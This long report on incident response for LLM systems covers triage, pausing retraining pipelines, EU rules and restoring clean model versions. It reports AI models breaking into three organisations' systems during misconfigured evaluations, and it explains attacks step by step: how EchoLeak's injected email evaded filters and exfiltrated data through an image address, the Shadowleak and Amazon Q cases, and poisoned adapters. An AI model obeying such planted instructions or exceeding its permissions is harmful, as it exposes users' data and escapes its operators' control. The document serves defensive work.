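| EchoLeak, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, an automatic image request | Yes, the email stays in the mailbox | Security ticket; pause the link to outside email |
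| ChatGPT caching bug, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Security ticket; pause the service |
| Anthropic's three bugs, 2025 | No | No | No | Not directly | Not in Anthropic's systems | Ordinary repair |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes, public posts | Not in the weights, according to xAI | Security ticket; pause posting |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Not needed | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Possibly, in other organisations' systems | Security ticket; pause the evaluations |

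EchoLeak is the clearest attack of the five, although only researchers are known to have carried it out. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs built a working version in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. As Reddy and Gujral reconstruct it, the attacker sends the victim an email. Later the victim asks Copilot about something else, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email make Copilot put the most sensitive details it has found into the web address of an image. The victim's device then tries to load the image, and the request delivers the details to the attacker without the victim having to click on anything.

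The attack had to get past three defences. The email was worded like an ordinary request to a human colleague to avoid Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers but missed a variant that puts the address at the end of the text. The display loaded images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request.

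Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and disclosed it on 11 June, with no evidence that anyone had exploited it. By the test above, Microsoft had grounds to cut a link in January, perhaps by excluding email from outside senders from Copilot's retrieval while leaving the rest running. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft's later changes reportedly included a similar option. Leaving the link open created a risk that someone else would find the flaw before it was fixed, though that doesn't seem to have happened.

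The ChatGPT bug of March 2023 exposed users' data without an attacker, and the model worked normally throughout. A triage rule that began by looking for an attacker would have sent it to ordinary repair. OpenAI's account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023), traced the bug to an open-source library that connected ChatGPT's servers to a cache, a fast temporary store of users' data. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection and went to whoever made the next request. This usually produced an error message, but sometimes the reply was of the expected kind and a user saw the titles of a stranger's conversations. Some payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window may also have been visible to others. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline to fix the bug.

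Anthropic's bugs of August and September 2025 had milder results, though one of them also sent data to the wrong place. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests for that model on 5 August and, after a routine change to how traffic was distributed, 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. A separate misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third bug, in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips, sometimes gave wrong results when the system was selecting the most likely next words. It came and went depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on.

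The postmortem describes users getting worse answers, not answers meant for other people, so ordinary repair was the right category. Anthropic's public status page listed the problem as *Model output quality* (2025). For Anthropic's customers, however, the effects could persist after the fix. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If someone accepted a faulty edit, it stayed in their code after Anthropic had fixed the routing. A company that stored Claude's answers in a retrieval index or an agent's memory would have kept the bad ones too.

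An accurate description of a bug's cause can understate its risk, as happened with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. Four days later, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, separate from the language model. It said the update had been live for 16 hours and had restored old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which made the bot repeat extremist views from users' posts. Outsiders have only xAI's word for the details, but on this account the cause was a code fault. That fault still let anyone on X steer what Grok published under its own name for 16 hours. Even if the model's weights were untouched, a training job that collected posts from X that day could have picked up Grok's.

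In the most recent case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The misconfiguration was accidental, and the break-ins did not depend on text from an outsider. It was still a security matter, regardless of intent, because the models crossed other organisations' permission boundaries and acted inside their systems. A later section covers what Anthropic stopped and restarted afterwards.

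### How vulnerability programmes draw the line

Large software companies have had to write down which AI faults count as security flaws, partly because they pay outsiders to report them. Microsoft (2023) first added AI categories to its severity rules in August of that year. Under the current rules, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it lets an attacker do. The rating is Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data or take privileged actions as that user without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click on something. Getting a service to reveal its system prompt doesn't count as a vulnerability. Microsoft assesses reports of harmful content, such as hate speech or false information about elections, separately. It decides whether each report is in scope for investigation but doesn't rate its severity.

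Google drew a similar line after more hesitation. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a vulnerability, which has a loophole to fix, from an "abuse risk", which often comes with a useful feature and needs protective measures instead. In its first year of paying for reports on generative AI, Google received over 140, and about one in six led a product team to change something, roughly the same rate as for its other products. It excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its own restrictions) because they mostly affect the user's own session, because duplicates are hard to identify and only the first reporter gets paid, and because any model may have an unlimited supply of them.

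Researchers asked Google to reconsider excluding jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's AI programme of October 2025 still excludes them, along with prompt injections and alignment issues, and directs people to report them with the feedback buttons in its products. The programme covers attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data without the user's approval or copy a model's weights. If a prompt injection in an email led to stolen data, the bug should therefore qualify because of the theft, though the injection alone would not.

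Google and Microsoft both classify a fault mainly by its effect, but they differ on persistence. Google's list includes lasting manipulation of a victim's "AI environment", which should cover a planted memory. Microsoft's tables of common AI vulnerabilities have no row for poisoned training data or memory, though Microsoft reserves the right to classify faults not listed there.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each known flaw in a product an identifier. Many vendors assign the identifiers for their own products, and AI flaws get a severity score on the same ten-point scale as other flaws. Microsoft's entry for EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711, describes it as "AI command injection", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Microsoft scored it 9.3, which is critical, while the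 US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, which is high. Matsuoka notes that both records describe a leak that an attacker can cause over a network without privileges or user action. A flaw scores higher if it affects resources that another component controls, and raters can reasonably disagree about whether it does when an assistant can read everything its user can.

The ChatGPT caching bug has an entry too, CVE-2023-28858, but under the name of the open-source library. The CVE catalogue records flaws in products that others may also use. One company's poisoned adapter wouldn't normally get an entry, so the lack of a CVE number doesn't mean a fault is harmless.

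The companies' programmes have a similar limit. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because of how it pays rewards, which has no bearing on whether a training job should run. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that AI flaws often lie outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. A company can borrow the principle of judging bugs by their effect, but it will need to add its own question about persistence.

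### How suspicious to be

Some people would treat every unexplained behaviour as a security matter until someone shows it isn't. Schneier doesn't go that far, but he calls the "break" and "continue" error an integrity failure, and protecting integrity is part of a security team's job. *AI incident response plans*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise says plans should cover inaccurate and biased outputs as well as attacks.

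EchoLeak is the best practical argument for this view. The victim would have seen at most a broken link or image. The attacker's email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer gave no hint of where the problem came from. An employee who noticed might have reported a display fault. The help desk would have passed the report to the team that maintains the interface, which might well have closed it as trivial while the email stayed in the mailbox, where a later question could trigger the attack again. Sometimes the victim's company can't see even that much. Matsuoka describes Shadowleak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, in which the stolen data could leave directly from OpenAI's servers without appearing in the user's browser or in the logs of the company's own machines.

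A report filed as a quality problem can also wait a long time for investigation. Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, but the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't investigate until late that month. Its standard tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A leak with equally vague symptoms could have gone uninvestigated for about three weeks.

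The opposing worry is that a team that treats every bug as urgent will soon stop reading the reports. Too many reports have already strained bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Google's *Expanding Transparency*, from late 2026, says duplicate reports have risen to 15 times their 2023 level and the average report is three times as long, now that AI agents find flaws and write them up. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software because most of the automated ones were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had ended their bounty programme in January, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source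 bug bounty program* quotes Linux kernel maintainers describing themselves as "completely overwhelmed".

OWASP's guide similarly advises teaching employees that not every successful prompt injection needs to be reported or escalated. For example, a customer who gets the support assistant to answer in rhyme has successfully injected a prompt, but employees don't need to report it. The advice is about what ordinary staff should report and doesn't cover what a security team can ignore.

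The bounty programmes are an imperfect comparison, because strangers with a financial motive write those reports, whereas a company sets the thresholds of its own monitors. But the proportion of false alerts can be just as discouraging. Suppose the support assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day and a monitor flags 2% of the harmless ones, producing 40 false alerts a day, or 3,600 in 90 days. If one real attack occurs in that time and sets off one alert, staff who close every alert unread will be right 3,600 times and wrong once, so the habit forms easily.

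Requiring two signals before raising an alert reduces false alarms. OWASP suggests alerts that need two changes at once, such as a 20% drop in the model's confidence and a tripling of unusual inputs. If each of two signals flags 2% of harmless conversations and they are independent, both will flag only 0.04%, which is less than one conversation a day. Real signals tend to change together, for example when a new product brings in new questions, so the actual reduction would be smaller. The combined alert also misses attacks that trigger only one of the signals.

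Ignoring the many bug reports isn't safe either, since some describe real flaws. TechRadar reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed 79 flaws in March 2026 and 966 in September, and links the increase to AI models that are good at finding flaws.

The cautious side has the better case for the first few minutes, because asking five questions takes little time and a missed leak could do a lot of harm. After that, the objection about workload is stronger, and a complaint that gets five clear noes can go to ordinary repair. Whoever answers the questions has to examine the fault itself rather than rely on its label. For a broken image, that means reading the whole web address the image was supposed to load from. In EchoLeak, the address began with a Microsoft Teams domain, so someone who checked only the domain would have found nothing wrong.

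## What to pause, who decides and in what order

On Thursday afternoon, the support assistant's staff decide that they need a pause because of the refund document. The next index refresh is less than 55 minutes away, and the next training run is less than 11 hours away. If they switch off only the training job, the refresh and both connectors will keep running. Switching off everything would leave customers without an assistant and could destroy evidence if done carelessly.

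### The steps in order

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* lists many containment measures but doesn't arrange them into a procedure for a retraining pipeline. The steps below put some of those measures in order. They also cover schedules, retries and failover, and the reasons for these additions come from how the jobs work.

1. **Stop the harm that is happening now.** Customers are still hearing the false refund rule, so staff take over all questions about refunds. In other incidents the quickest measure might be an emergency filter on prompts, a limit on the number of requests or a block on one user, all of which CoSAI suggests. A small measure is best at this stage because it disturbs the least evidence.
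2. **Copy the evidence that will disappear soonest.** The 16:00 refresh may overwrite the planted passages, so the index comes first. Monday's adapter comes next, because Friday's run may delete it. Staff also save the queues of unsent requests and the records of which documents the assistant retrieved and which tools it called. They note who made each copy and when, and compute a checksum so that they can show later that nobody has changed it.
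3. **Disable schedules, triggers and automatic promotion.** A schedule starts a job at a set time, while a trigger starts it when something happens, such as the arrival of the thousandth new conversation. Turning these off prevents new runs, but someone has to stop a run already under way separately. Promotion needs its own switch because a finished adapter may be waiting for its tests.
4. **Fix the model version in use.** Engineers write one exact version into the configuration file, so that the deployment tool maintains their choice instead of undoing it. This doesn't make the version trustworthy. Thursday's adapter is still suspect, but investigators will at least know which model gave each answer after the pause.
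5. **Stop index refreshes and memory writes.** A refresh left on can put the planted passages back after someone removes them. An agent that can still write to its memory may save new notes based on contaminated old ones. Both can usually go on reading.
6. **Revoke or narrow the connectors' credentials.** Turning a connector off inside the assistant doesn't help if a thief has copied its credentials, so the system at the other end has to stop accepting them. Staff need to revoke the longer-lived credential as well as the current access token, or the connector will simply obtain a new token. If the company can't do without a link, it can narrow the permissions, for instance by letting the assistant look up orders but not change them.
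7. **Disable retries and failover that would restore the link.** Suppose 40 emails promising the wrong refund are waiting when staff revoke the email credentials. The software will keep trying to send them, and may succeed days later when somebody restores the connector. Staff should hold the queue for review instead of emptying it, because it shows whom the assistant was about to misinform. They also need to apply the pause to any standby system.
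8. **Quarantine new feedback, but keep recording it.** New conversations and ratings go into a store that the training job can't read. The company still needs them, because an attacker may return during the investigation and because it will have to find the customers who received wrong answers.
9. **Test that the pause holds.** Someone tries to start a training run, makes a request through each connector and puts a harmless file in the file store to see whether it reaches the index after 16:00. The training attempt should use a few made-up examples and have no route to promotion, in case it succeeds. Staff look again after 02:00, since a job that nobody listed may become visible only when it runs.

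This order suits a team that doesn't yet know much about the incident. The automatic job due to run next should move up, so the support assistant's staff would stop the 16:00 refresh before the 02:00 training schedule. If an attacker were using the email connector, revoking its credentials would come first because that would stop the harm.

Some containment measures destroy evidence. For systems with memory, CoSAI suggests purging the conversation history, which removes any instructions hidden in it but also the record of how they got there. Staff should copy the history before they purge it.

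### When speed and evidence conflict

CoSAI calls for forensic copies before containment, while OWASP sets a 15-minute target for starting to contain a critical incident. Whether a team can do both depends mostly on how much it has to copy. At 100 megabytes a second, a 200-megabyte adapter takes two seconds to copy. A base model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes about 23 minutes, and two terabytes of index and logs take five and a half hours.

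Large items often don't need to be copied immediately. If no automatic job changes the base model, staff can record its checksum, protect it from deletion and copy it the next day. Many storage systems can take a snapshot, which preserves the state at one moment without copying everything first. Most of the steps above destroy very little. Turning off a schedule changes one setting, and revoking a credential leaves the logs intact. The main risk to evidence comes from measures that delete or replace something, such as resetting a memory or rolling back a model, and from restarting a server that holds evidence only in its working memory.

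When a team can't both contain an incident immediately and copy the evidence first, it should compare the harm likely to happen during the copying with what it would lose by not copying. Containment comes first if customers' data is leaving the company, because the data can't be retrieved, or if someone could get hurt. If the harm is slow or easy to reverse, as with a few wrong refunds, the team can copy first, provided that it finishes before the next automatic job.

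A team that has to contain an incident before collecting evidence can still limit how much evidence it loses. Cutting a network connection usually preserves more than deleting files or switching off a machine. One person should write down what the system was doing, what the team changed and what evidence it expects to lose. Some of the missing history may survive elsewhere, and CoSAI points to the logs of connected components, such as web servers and databases.

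Losing evidence can also cause harm later. If an engineer deletes the refund document without keeping a copy or its upload record, the company may never learn whether an outsider put it there, and the same outsider could upload another. Because storage is finite, CoSAI advises companies to decide during system design what to retain. If a pipeline overwrites its index every hour, that decision largely determines what evidence investigators will have.

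The support assistant's staff can avoid most of the conflict by taking over refund questions within minutes, then copying the index before 16:00. If the index is too large to copy by then, they can stop the refresh first and copy it afterwards.

### Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act

Providers of some AI systems in the European Union also have a legal duty to preserve evidence. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Paragraph 6, as published in the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes".

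The rule is narrow. A serious incident involves a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An assistant that answers questions about refunds would rarely fall under the rule. A system that decides who gets a loan might, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses biased credit scoring as an example.

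The Article's wording concerns investigations, so it doesn't obviously cover a pause that a company orders to stop harm. The draft guidance is broader and treats any change that could hinder the authorities' assessment as an alteration. Its examples include software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified logs. Under that interpretation, a pause could count because it changes the configuration. So could a nightly job that overwrites training data, although the draft doesn't discuss automatic jobs. A company could probably defend stopping such a job more easily than leaving it on.

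The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't have to wait for their permission. It can also file an incomplete first report, so in an emergency the rule may delay it only by the time it takes to send a message. A provider generally has up to 15 days to report, or 10 days after a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. But if it wants to replace a suspect model on the first day, it has to inform the authorities that day.

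Companies that use another firm's high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which means within 24 hours under the European Commission's draft. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the provider's obligations would apply to the company using the system under the same draft.

It is less clear when all this takes effect. The AI Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, didn't postpone the chapter containing Article 73. It did postpone the main high-risk rules. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

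The postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. Article 73 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but most of the high-risk category it depends on has not yet taken effect. The amended Act also excludes most high-risk systems already in use before the later dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Commentators disagree about when Article 73 applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, whereas Pinsent Masons, a law firm, listed incident reporting among the delayed rules when lawmakers reached their provisional deal. The later dates may well prove right in practice, but a provider whose system could count as high-risk loses little by informing the authorities before it alters anything.

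### Who may order a pause

CoSAI's example table of responsibilities, which companies are meant to adapt, includes a row for taking a model offline. The incident commander, who leads the response, is accountable for the decision, and an AI or machine-learning engineer carries it out. Legal and compliance staff advise, and communications staff are informed.

If an engineer discovers a poisoned document at 01:30 and has to reach both a commander and a lawyer before stopping the nightly training job, the job may start while she is still calling them. A company can prevent this by having its lawyers agree the conditions for a pause in advance and letting the on-call engineer stop the job alone when those conditions are met. She then tells the commander, who can reverse the decision in the morning. CoSAI similarly recommends deciding who has the authority to disable a system or roll it back, and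 the thresholds for doing so.

Who can order a pause should depend on its consequences. Skipping one night's training leaves the support assistant a day out of date, so the engineer on call can decide. Taking the whole assistant offline affects every customer, so the commander should normally decide, unless data is leaking while the engineer is still trying to reach them. Lifting a pause calls for more caution than ordering one, because a mistaken restart can undo the repair. The person named to lift it shouldn't be someone whose main job is keeping the service available.

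The plan needs to name a person and a deputy who may stop each training schedule, index refresh and connector, because these often belong to different teams. For example, the machine-learning team may run the 02:00 job while the IT department holds the email credentials. CoSAI's row about taking a model offline doesn't establish who has this authority.

A company also cannot pause everything it depends on. If it rents the base model from a provider, it can often request an exact version instead of the newest one, but only the provider can stop the provider's updates. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model and the servers that run it, and customers responsible for prompts, filters, compliance and detecting incidents. A customer therefore needs to know whom to contact at the provider outside office hours.

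### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) includes a rule for cases in which staff can't tell whether an alarm is real. It describes monitoring in several stages. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and available reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

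OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system sends its highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under OpenAI's rule, work stops by default unless somebody can show that the alarm is false. The five-question test treats unknowns the same way. This default is the most useful part of the rule for other organisations, because without one, an unsure team tends to keep investigating while the job runs.

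The first 30 minutes in the rule are a target, and people have to carry out the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the teams must "immediately pause" if they can't dismiss the alert, but OpenAI's own wording is less strict. Even when everything runs on time, an hour can pass between detection and pause. An agent with working credentials can do a great deal in that time, so staff who already have good evidence shouldn't use all the time allowed.

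OpenAI requires this monitoring when any model at least as capable as one called Sol undergoes reinforcement learning or evaluations that involve tools. On 7 August it determined that a newer model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and then extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though OpenAI says the figure varies substantially between workloads. If those models made up a tenth of OpenAI's computing, the overhead would be 2% of the company's total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the monitored share, so outsiders can't calculate the total overhead. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

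The support assistant's company could adopt the default, but with a deadline tied to the next automatic job. Staff found the false rule at 15:05, so two half-hours would end at 16:05, five minutes after the refresh. It would be better to stop the refresh if nobody can show by 15:50 that the document is harmless.

### The case against a full pause

Stopping everything can do harm, even though it is simple to order and explain. If a person needs ten minutes for each of the support assistant's 2,000 daily conversations, replacing the assistant would take 333 hours of work a day, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts, and the company probably doesn't have them. If one conversation in ten concerns refunds, handing only those to staff would take about four people.

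A full pause can also weaken a company's defences. Some companies regularly retrain their abuse filters on new examples of fraud, and a frozen filter misses more fraud each week as fraudsters change their wording. A ban on all new deployments would also block the emergency prompt filter that CoSAI recommends for containment. The tool that installs new adapters may install software updates as well, so a freeze of several weeks could leave known flaws unpatched on a recently attacked system.

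Retraining may also be the repair. Souly and colleagues weakened a backdoor by training on corrective examples. This supports a training run that a person starts, on examples that a person has checked, but not leaving the 02:00 job on, because that job would train on whatever customers and the assistant said on Thursday.

OpenAI paused only part of its work after the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. OpenAI says that meeting its stricter standards has brought great cost and delays to its research.

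OpenAI decided which runs to stop based on what each could access. This is quicker than working out which runs have misbehaved, because permissions are on record and a model's behaviour takes time to investigate. But it also stops harmless work.

The support assistant has three realistic options:

| Type of pause | What stops | What customers get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The assistant, all its jobs and both connectors | Staff answer every question | The company needs about 42 people a day, and filters and fixes may wait |
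| Partial | Refund answers, training, promotion and index refreshes | The assistant answers everything else, with both connectors on | A planted instruction that staff haven't found could still use the connectors |
| Read-only | Everything that changes or sends something, including email and edits to customer records | The assistant answers all questions from a fixed adapter and index | The false refund rule stays in the index, and the assistant can still disclose what it reads |

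A read-only pause isn't enough here by itself, because it leaves the contamination in place. The best choice on Thursday is probably to pair it with sending refund questions to staff. The assistant remains useful for most customers, and its answers can't change the weights or the index or go out by email. If the planted document turns out to contain hidden instructions as well as a false rule, the connector to customer records should be turned off too, because a read-only assistant can still tell one customer about another's order.

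### Rules for exceptions

Any pause that lasts more than a day or so will attract requests for exceptions, and some will be sensible. A few rules keep them from gradually ending the pause:

- The exception covers one named job or change and expires at a stated time.
- Someone other than the person asking for it approves it.
- The job takes nothing from the quarantined data.
- Staff first copy whatever the job will change, and they have a way to undo it.
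- The result goes into service only when a person puts it there.

An abuse-filter rule that an analyst writes by hand would usually pass, as would a security update from a software supplier once staff have checked that the file is genuine. Retraining the filter on this week's conversations would not pass, because those conversations are in quarantine. A repair run on checked examples can go ahead, provided staff hold the resulting adapter for review.

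Safety work shouldn't get an automatic exemption. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads to the new, more secure environments first, but still required them to meet the security standard. An abuse filter or monitor can also be contaminated if it was trained on the same data as the assistant.

### How pauses fail

A pause can look complete on the screen where somebody ordered it and still have gaps elsewhere.

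| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Nobody knew about a second scheduler, perhaps one that a former employee set up | A new adapter appears shortly after 02:00, but the main scheduler has no record of a run |
| The deployment tool restores the old configuration | A setting changes back within minutes, and the tool's log records a correction |
| A training run was already under way | The processors stay busy, and a new checkpoint appears after the pause |
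| Another system accepts an access token until it expires | That system's logs show requests after staff revoked the credentials |
| Traffic moves to a standby outside the pause | Answers come from two different model versions |
| Software sends its queued requests when a link returns | Customers receive a burst of old emails |
| The pause also stops the monitors | Alerts fall to zero |

Several of these are easy to find if the logs record the model version with every answer, as CoSAI recommends. If more than one version appears after the pause, something is still changing or traffic has moved. Logs from the connected systems are a useful second source, because a fault in the assistant's own logging doesn't affect them.

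Loss of monitoring is the easiest failure to misread, because a successful pause would also cause a sudden drop in alerts. Staff can tell the difference by sending a message that should trigger an alert. Before anyone restores the link, staff also need to check the length of the email queue, which takes a minute, and deal with any queued emails. Otherwise the emails will arrive in a burst that is visible only after it has done damage.

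Companies can look for these gaps before an incident. CoSAI suggests quarterly discussion exercises and, separately, hands-on drills to test and time containment procedures. For the support assistant, the company could order the full procedure one day and check the next morning whether a new adapter has appeared. It would lose at most one night's training and might find the second scheduler.

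## Finding the last trustworthy version and repairing the system

With the pause in place, the support assistant's staff can start working out what to restore. They want the newest version of each part that predates the compromise, so they first have to find out when the compromise began. An outsider may have planted other documents before the one somebody noticed on Thursday.

### Tracing each part to its inputs

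Every saved part of an LLM system comes from something else. An adapter comes from a base model, a set of conversations and a training script. A passage in the retrieval index comes from a file, and a memory entry comes from a session. Engineers call a record of these connections lineage. Investigators follow it backward from the symptom to find the source, then forward from the source to find everything it could have affected:

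1. They take a wrong answer and look up which model version gave it, and which documents and memory entries the assistant had retrieved.
2. They trace each of these back until they reach something from outside the pipeline, such as an uploaded file, a customer's message or a software update.
3. They search for other inputs with the same origin, such as the same account or similar wording, and find the earliest. The file store's log is a better guide to the date than the file itself, because whoever uploads a file can often change the date in it.
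4. They mark everything derived from that input as suspect, then everything derived from those parts, until nothing new turns up.
5. For each part, they pick the newest version without a mark.

The first step depends on good logs. CoSAI recommends recording the documents the system fetches for each answer. For agent memory, Matsuoka recommends recording where each entry came from, who wrote it, which customer it belongs to, what it was based on and how much to trust it.

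A company without such records has to treat everything made after the earliest suspect input as suspect. Detailed logs can narrow this down somewhat. Suppose staff find from the logs that 60 of the roughly 6,300 conversations since Monday at 11:00 drew on the refund document. They could probably clear Monday's other conversations, because Monday's adapter generated those answers. But from 02:00 on Tuesday a suspect adapter generated every answer, so a conversation could be affected even if the assistant never retrieved the document for it.

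### When the investigation finds an earlier document

On Thursday afternoon the choice looks easy because Monday's 02:00 adapter is the latest one that predates the refund document, and staff have already copied it. The matching index comes from Monday's 10:00 refresh.

Now suppose investigators search for other uploads from the same account and find a second planted document, about warranties, uploaded the previous Friday at 16:20.

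| | Refund document only | With the warranty document |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest suspect input | Monday, 10:05 | Previous Friday, 16:20 |
| First refresh that copied it | Monday, 11:00 | Friday, 17:00 |
| Suspect adapters | Tuesday to Thursday (three) | Saturday to Thursday (six) |
| Latest adapter that predates it | Monday, 02:00 | Friday, 02:00 |
| Latest index that predates it | Monday, 10:00 | Friday, 16:00 |
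| Does the pipeline still have that adapter? | Yes | No |

Monday's adapter is now suspect because it was trained on Sunday's conversations, and the warranty document had been in the index for two days by then. Staff want to use Friday's adapter instead, but Tuesday's run deleted it because the pipeline keeps only the four newest.

If no backup has a copy of the last clean adapter, the company has to train a replacement or run the base model without an adapter. If the nightly job starts from the base model each time, one run on the previous Thursday's conversations will produce a replacement. If each adapter builds on the one before, staff need an older clean adapter to start from, or they have to repeat every training run in the chain.

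The search could go on indefinitely, because nobody can prove that there isn't an even earlier document. Staff can reasonably stop at the first time the intruder could have got in, such as the first login to the account from an unfamiliar place. If they can't establish that time, they can go back further than the evidence requires, but the restored system will be older. The loss is small for an adapter that learned from one day's conversations. A month-old index is worse, because it will give customers old prices. The parts don't have to come from the same date, so the company can combine an old adapter with an index that it rebuilds from current files after checking them.

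### What a matching checksum shows

A known-good version needs an integrity check as well as an early date. Otherwise staff can't tell whether the file labelled "Monday" is still the one the pipeline saved on Monday. OWASP lists a mismatched checksum as a sign that somebody has modified a model. The company should keep its checksums where nobody can change them using the pipeline's credentials, since an intruder who can replace both the file and its checksum will leave no mismatch.

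A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A bill of materials lists all the parts of a system, with their versions and ideally their checksums. Matsuoka's list of what to record includes the base model, adapters, prompt templates, plug-ins, tool descriptions, policies, approved memory and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

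None of these records shows how a model behaves. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum only confirms that a file is the one somebody expected, and that a malicious file can come with a correct checksum of its own. For example, the pipeline trained Tuesday's adapter on conversations that may contain the false refund rule, then computed its checksum. The checksum still matches on Thursday because nobody has changed the file since, but if the adapter is poisoned, it was already poisoned when the pipeline computed the checksum.

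Confirming that a release came from its vendor doesn't show that it is safe either. Matsuoka describes how, in July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add a destructive instruction to Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant. Amazon's build process automatically included the instruction in an official release. The instruction was for the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources, and only a syntax error prevented this. A customer who checked the release's source would have correctly found that it came from Amazon, but would not have detected the instruction.

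Model files can also contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Microsoft recommends conventional malware scanning as the first defence against this. Staff should therefore scan an old file before loading it to test the model's behaviour.

### Comparing four repairs

Once staff know which parts are suspect, they have four ways to deal with a suspect model.

| Repair | What speaks for it | How it can fail |
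|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | It takes minutes, and staff know how that version behaved | The compromise is older than they think, or the old version has faults that a later one fixed |
| Retrain on verified data | It can keep recent learning that a rollback would lose | Reviewers miss poisoned examples, or the run starts from suspect weights |
| Remove the behaviour from the existing weights | It can save a large model when no clean version exists | The behaviour survives under another trigger, or a second backdoor remains |
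| Retire the component | Staff don't have to judge whether a repair worked | The system loses a function, or copies stay in use elsewhere |

Rolling back is usually the best choice when a clean version exists. But an adapter works properly only with the base model it was made for, so a company that has changed its base model since Monday has to restore the old one too.

Retraining takes longer because people have to verify the data. A reviewer spending a minute on each conversation would need 33 hours to check one day's 2,000 conversations. The review also has to be very thorough, since the fine-tuning backdoors of Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples, however much clean data there was. If an attacker had planted 1,000 examples over several weeks, reviewers who caught 95% of them would still miss 50. Training on conversations from before the earliest suspect input is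 safer. It also avoids answers written by suspect adapters, which might pass on a trait that no reviewer could see.

A component is easiest to retire when it is separate from the rest of the system. Tanveer notes that an adapter is easier to inspect and remove than a change to the base model's weights. The support assistant can run without its adapter and still look up refund rules in a clean index, though its answers might be less polished. Engineers sometimes merge the adapter into the base model for speed, and then they can no longer remove it as a separate part. Matsuoka warns that copies of a withdrawn model, and models derived from it, may remain in service.

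If the refund document is the only one, the support assistant should go back to Monday's adapter. If the warranty document is real too, the company should probably run the base model alone while it trains a replacement on older conversations. It has little reason to clean a suspect adapter that it can replace in one night. Removing a behaviour from the weights makes more sense for a base model, which most companies couldn't afford to train again.

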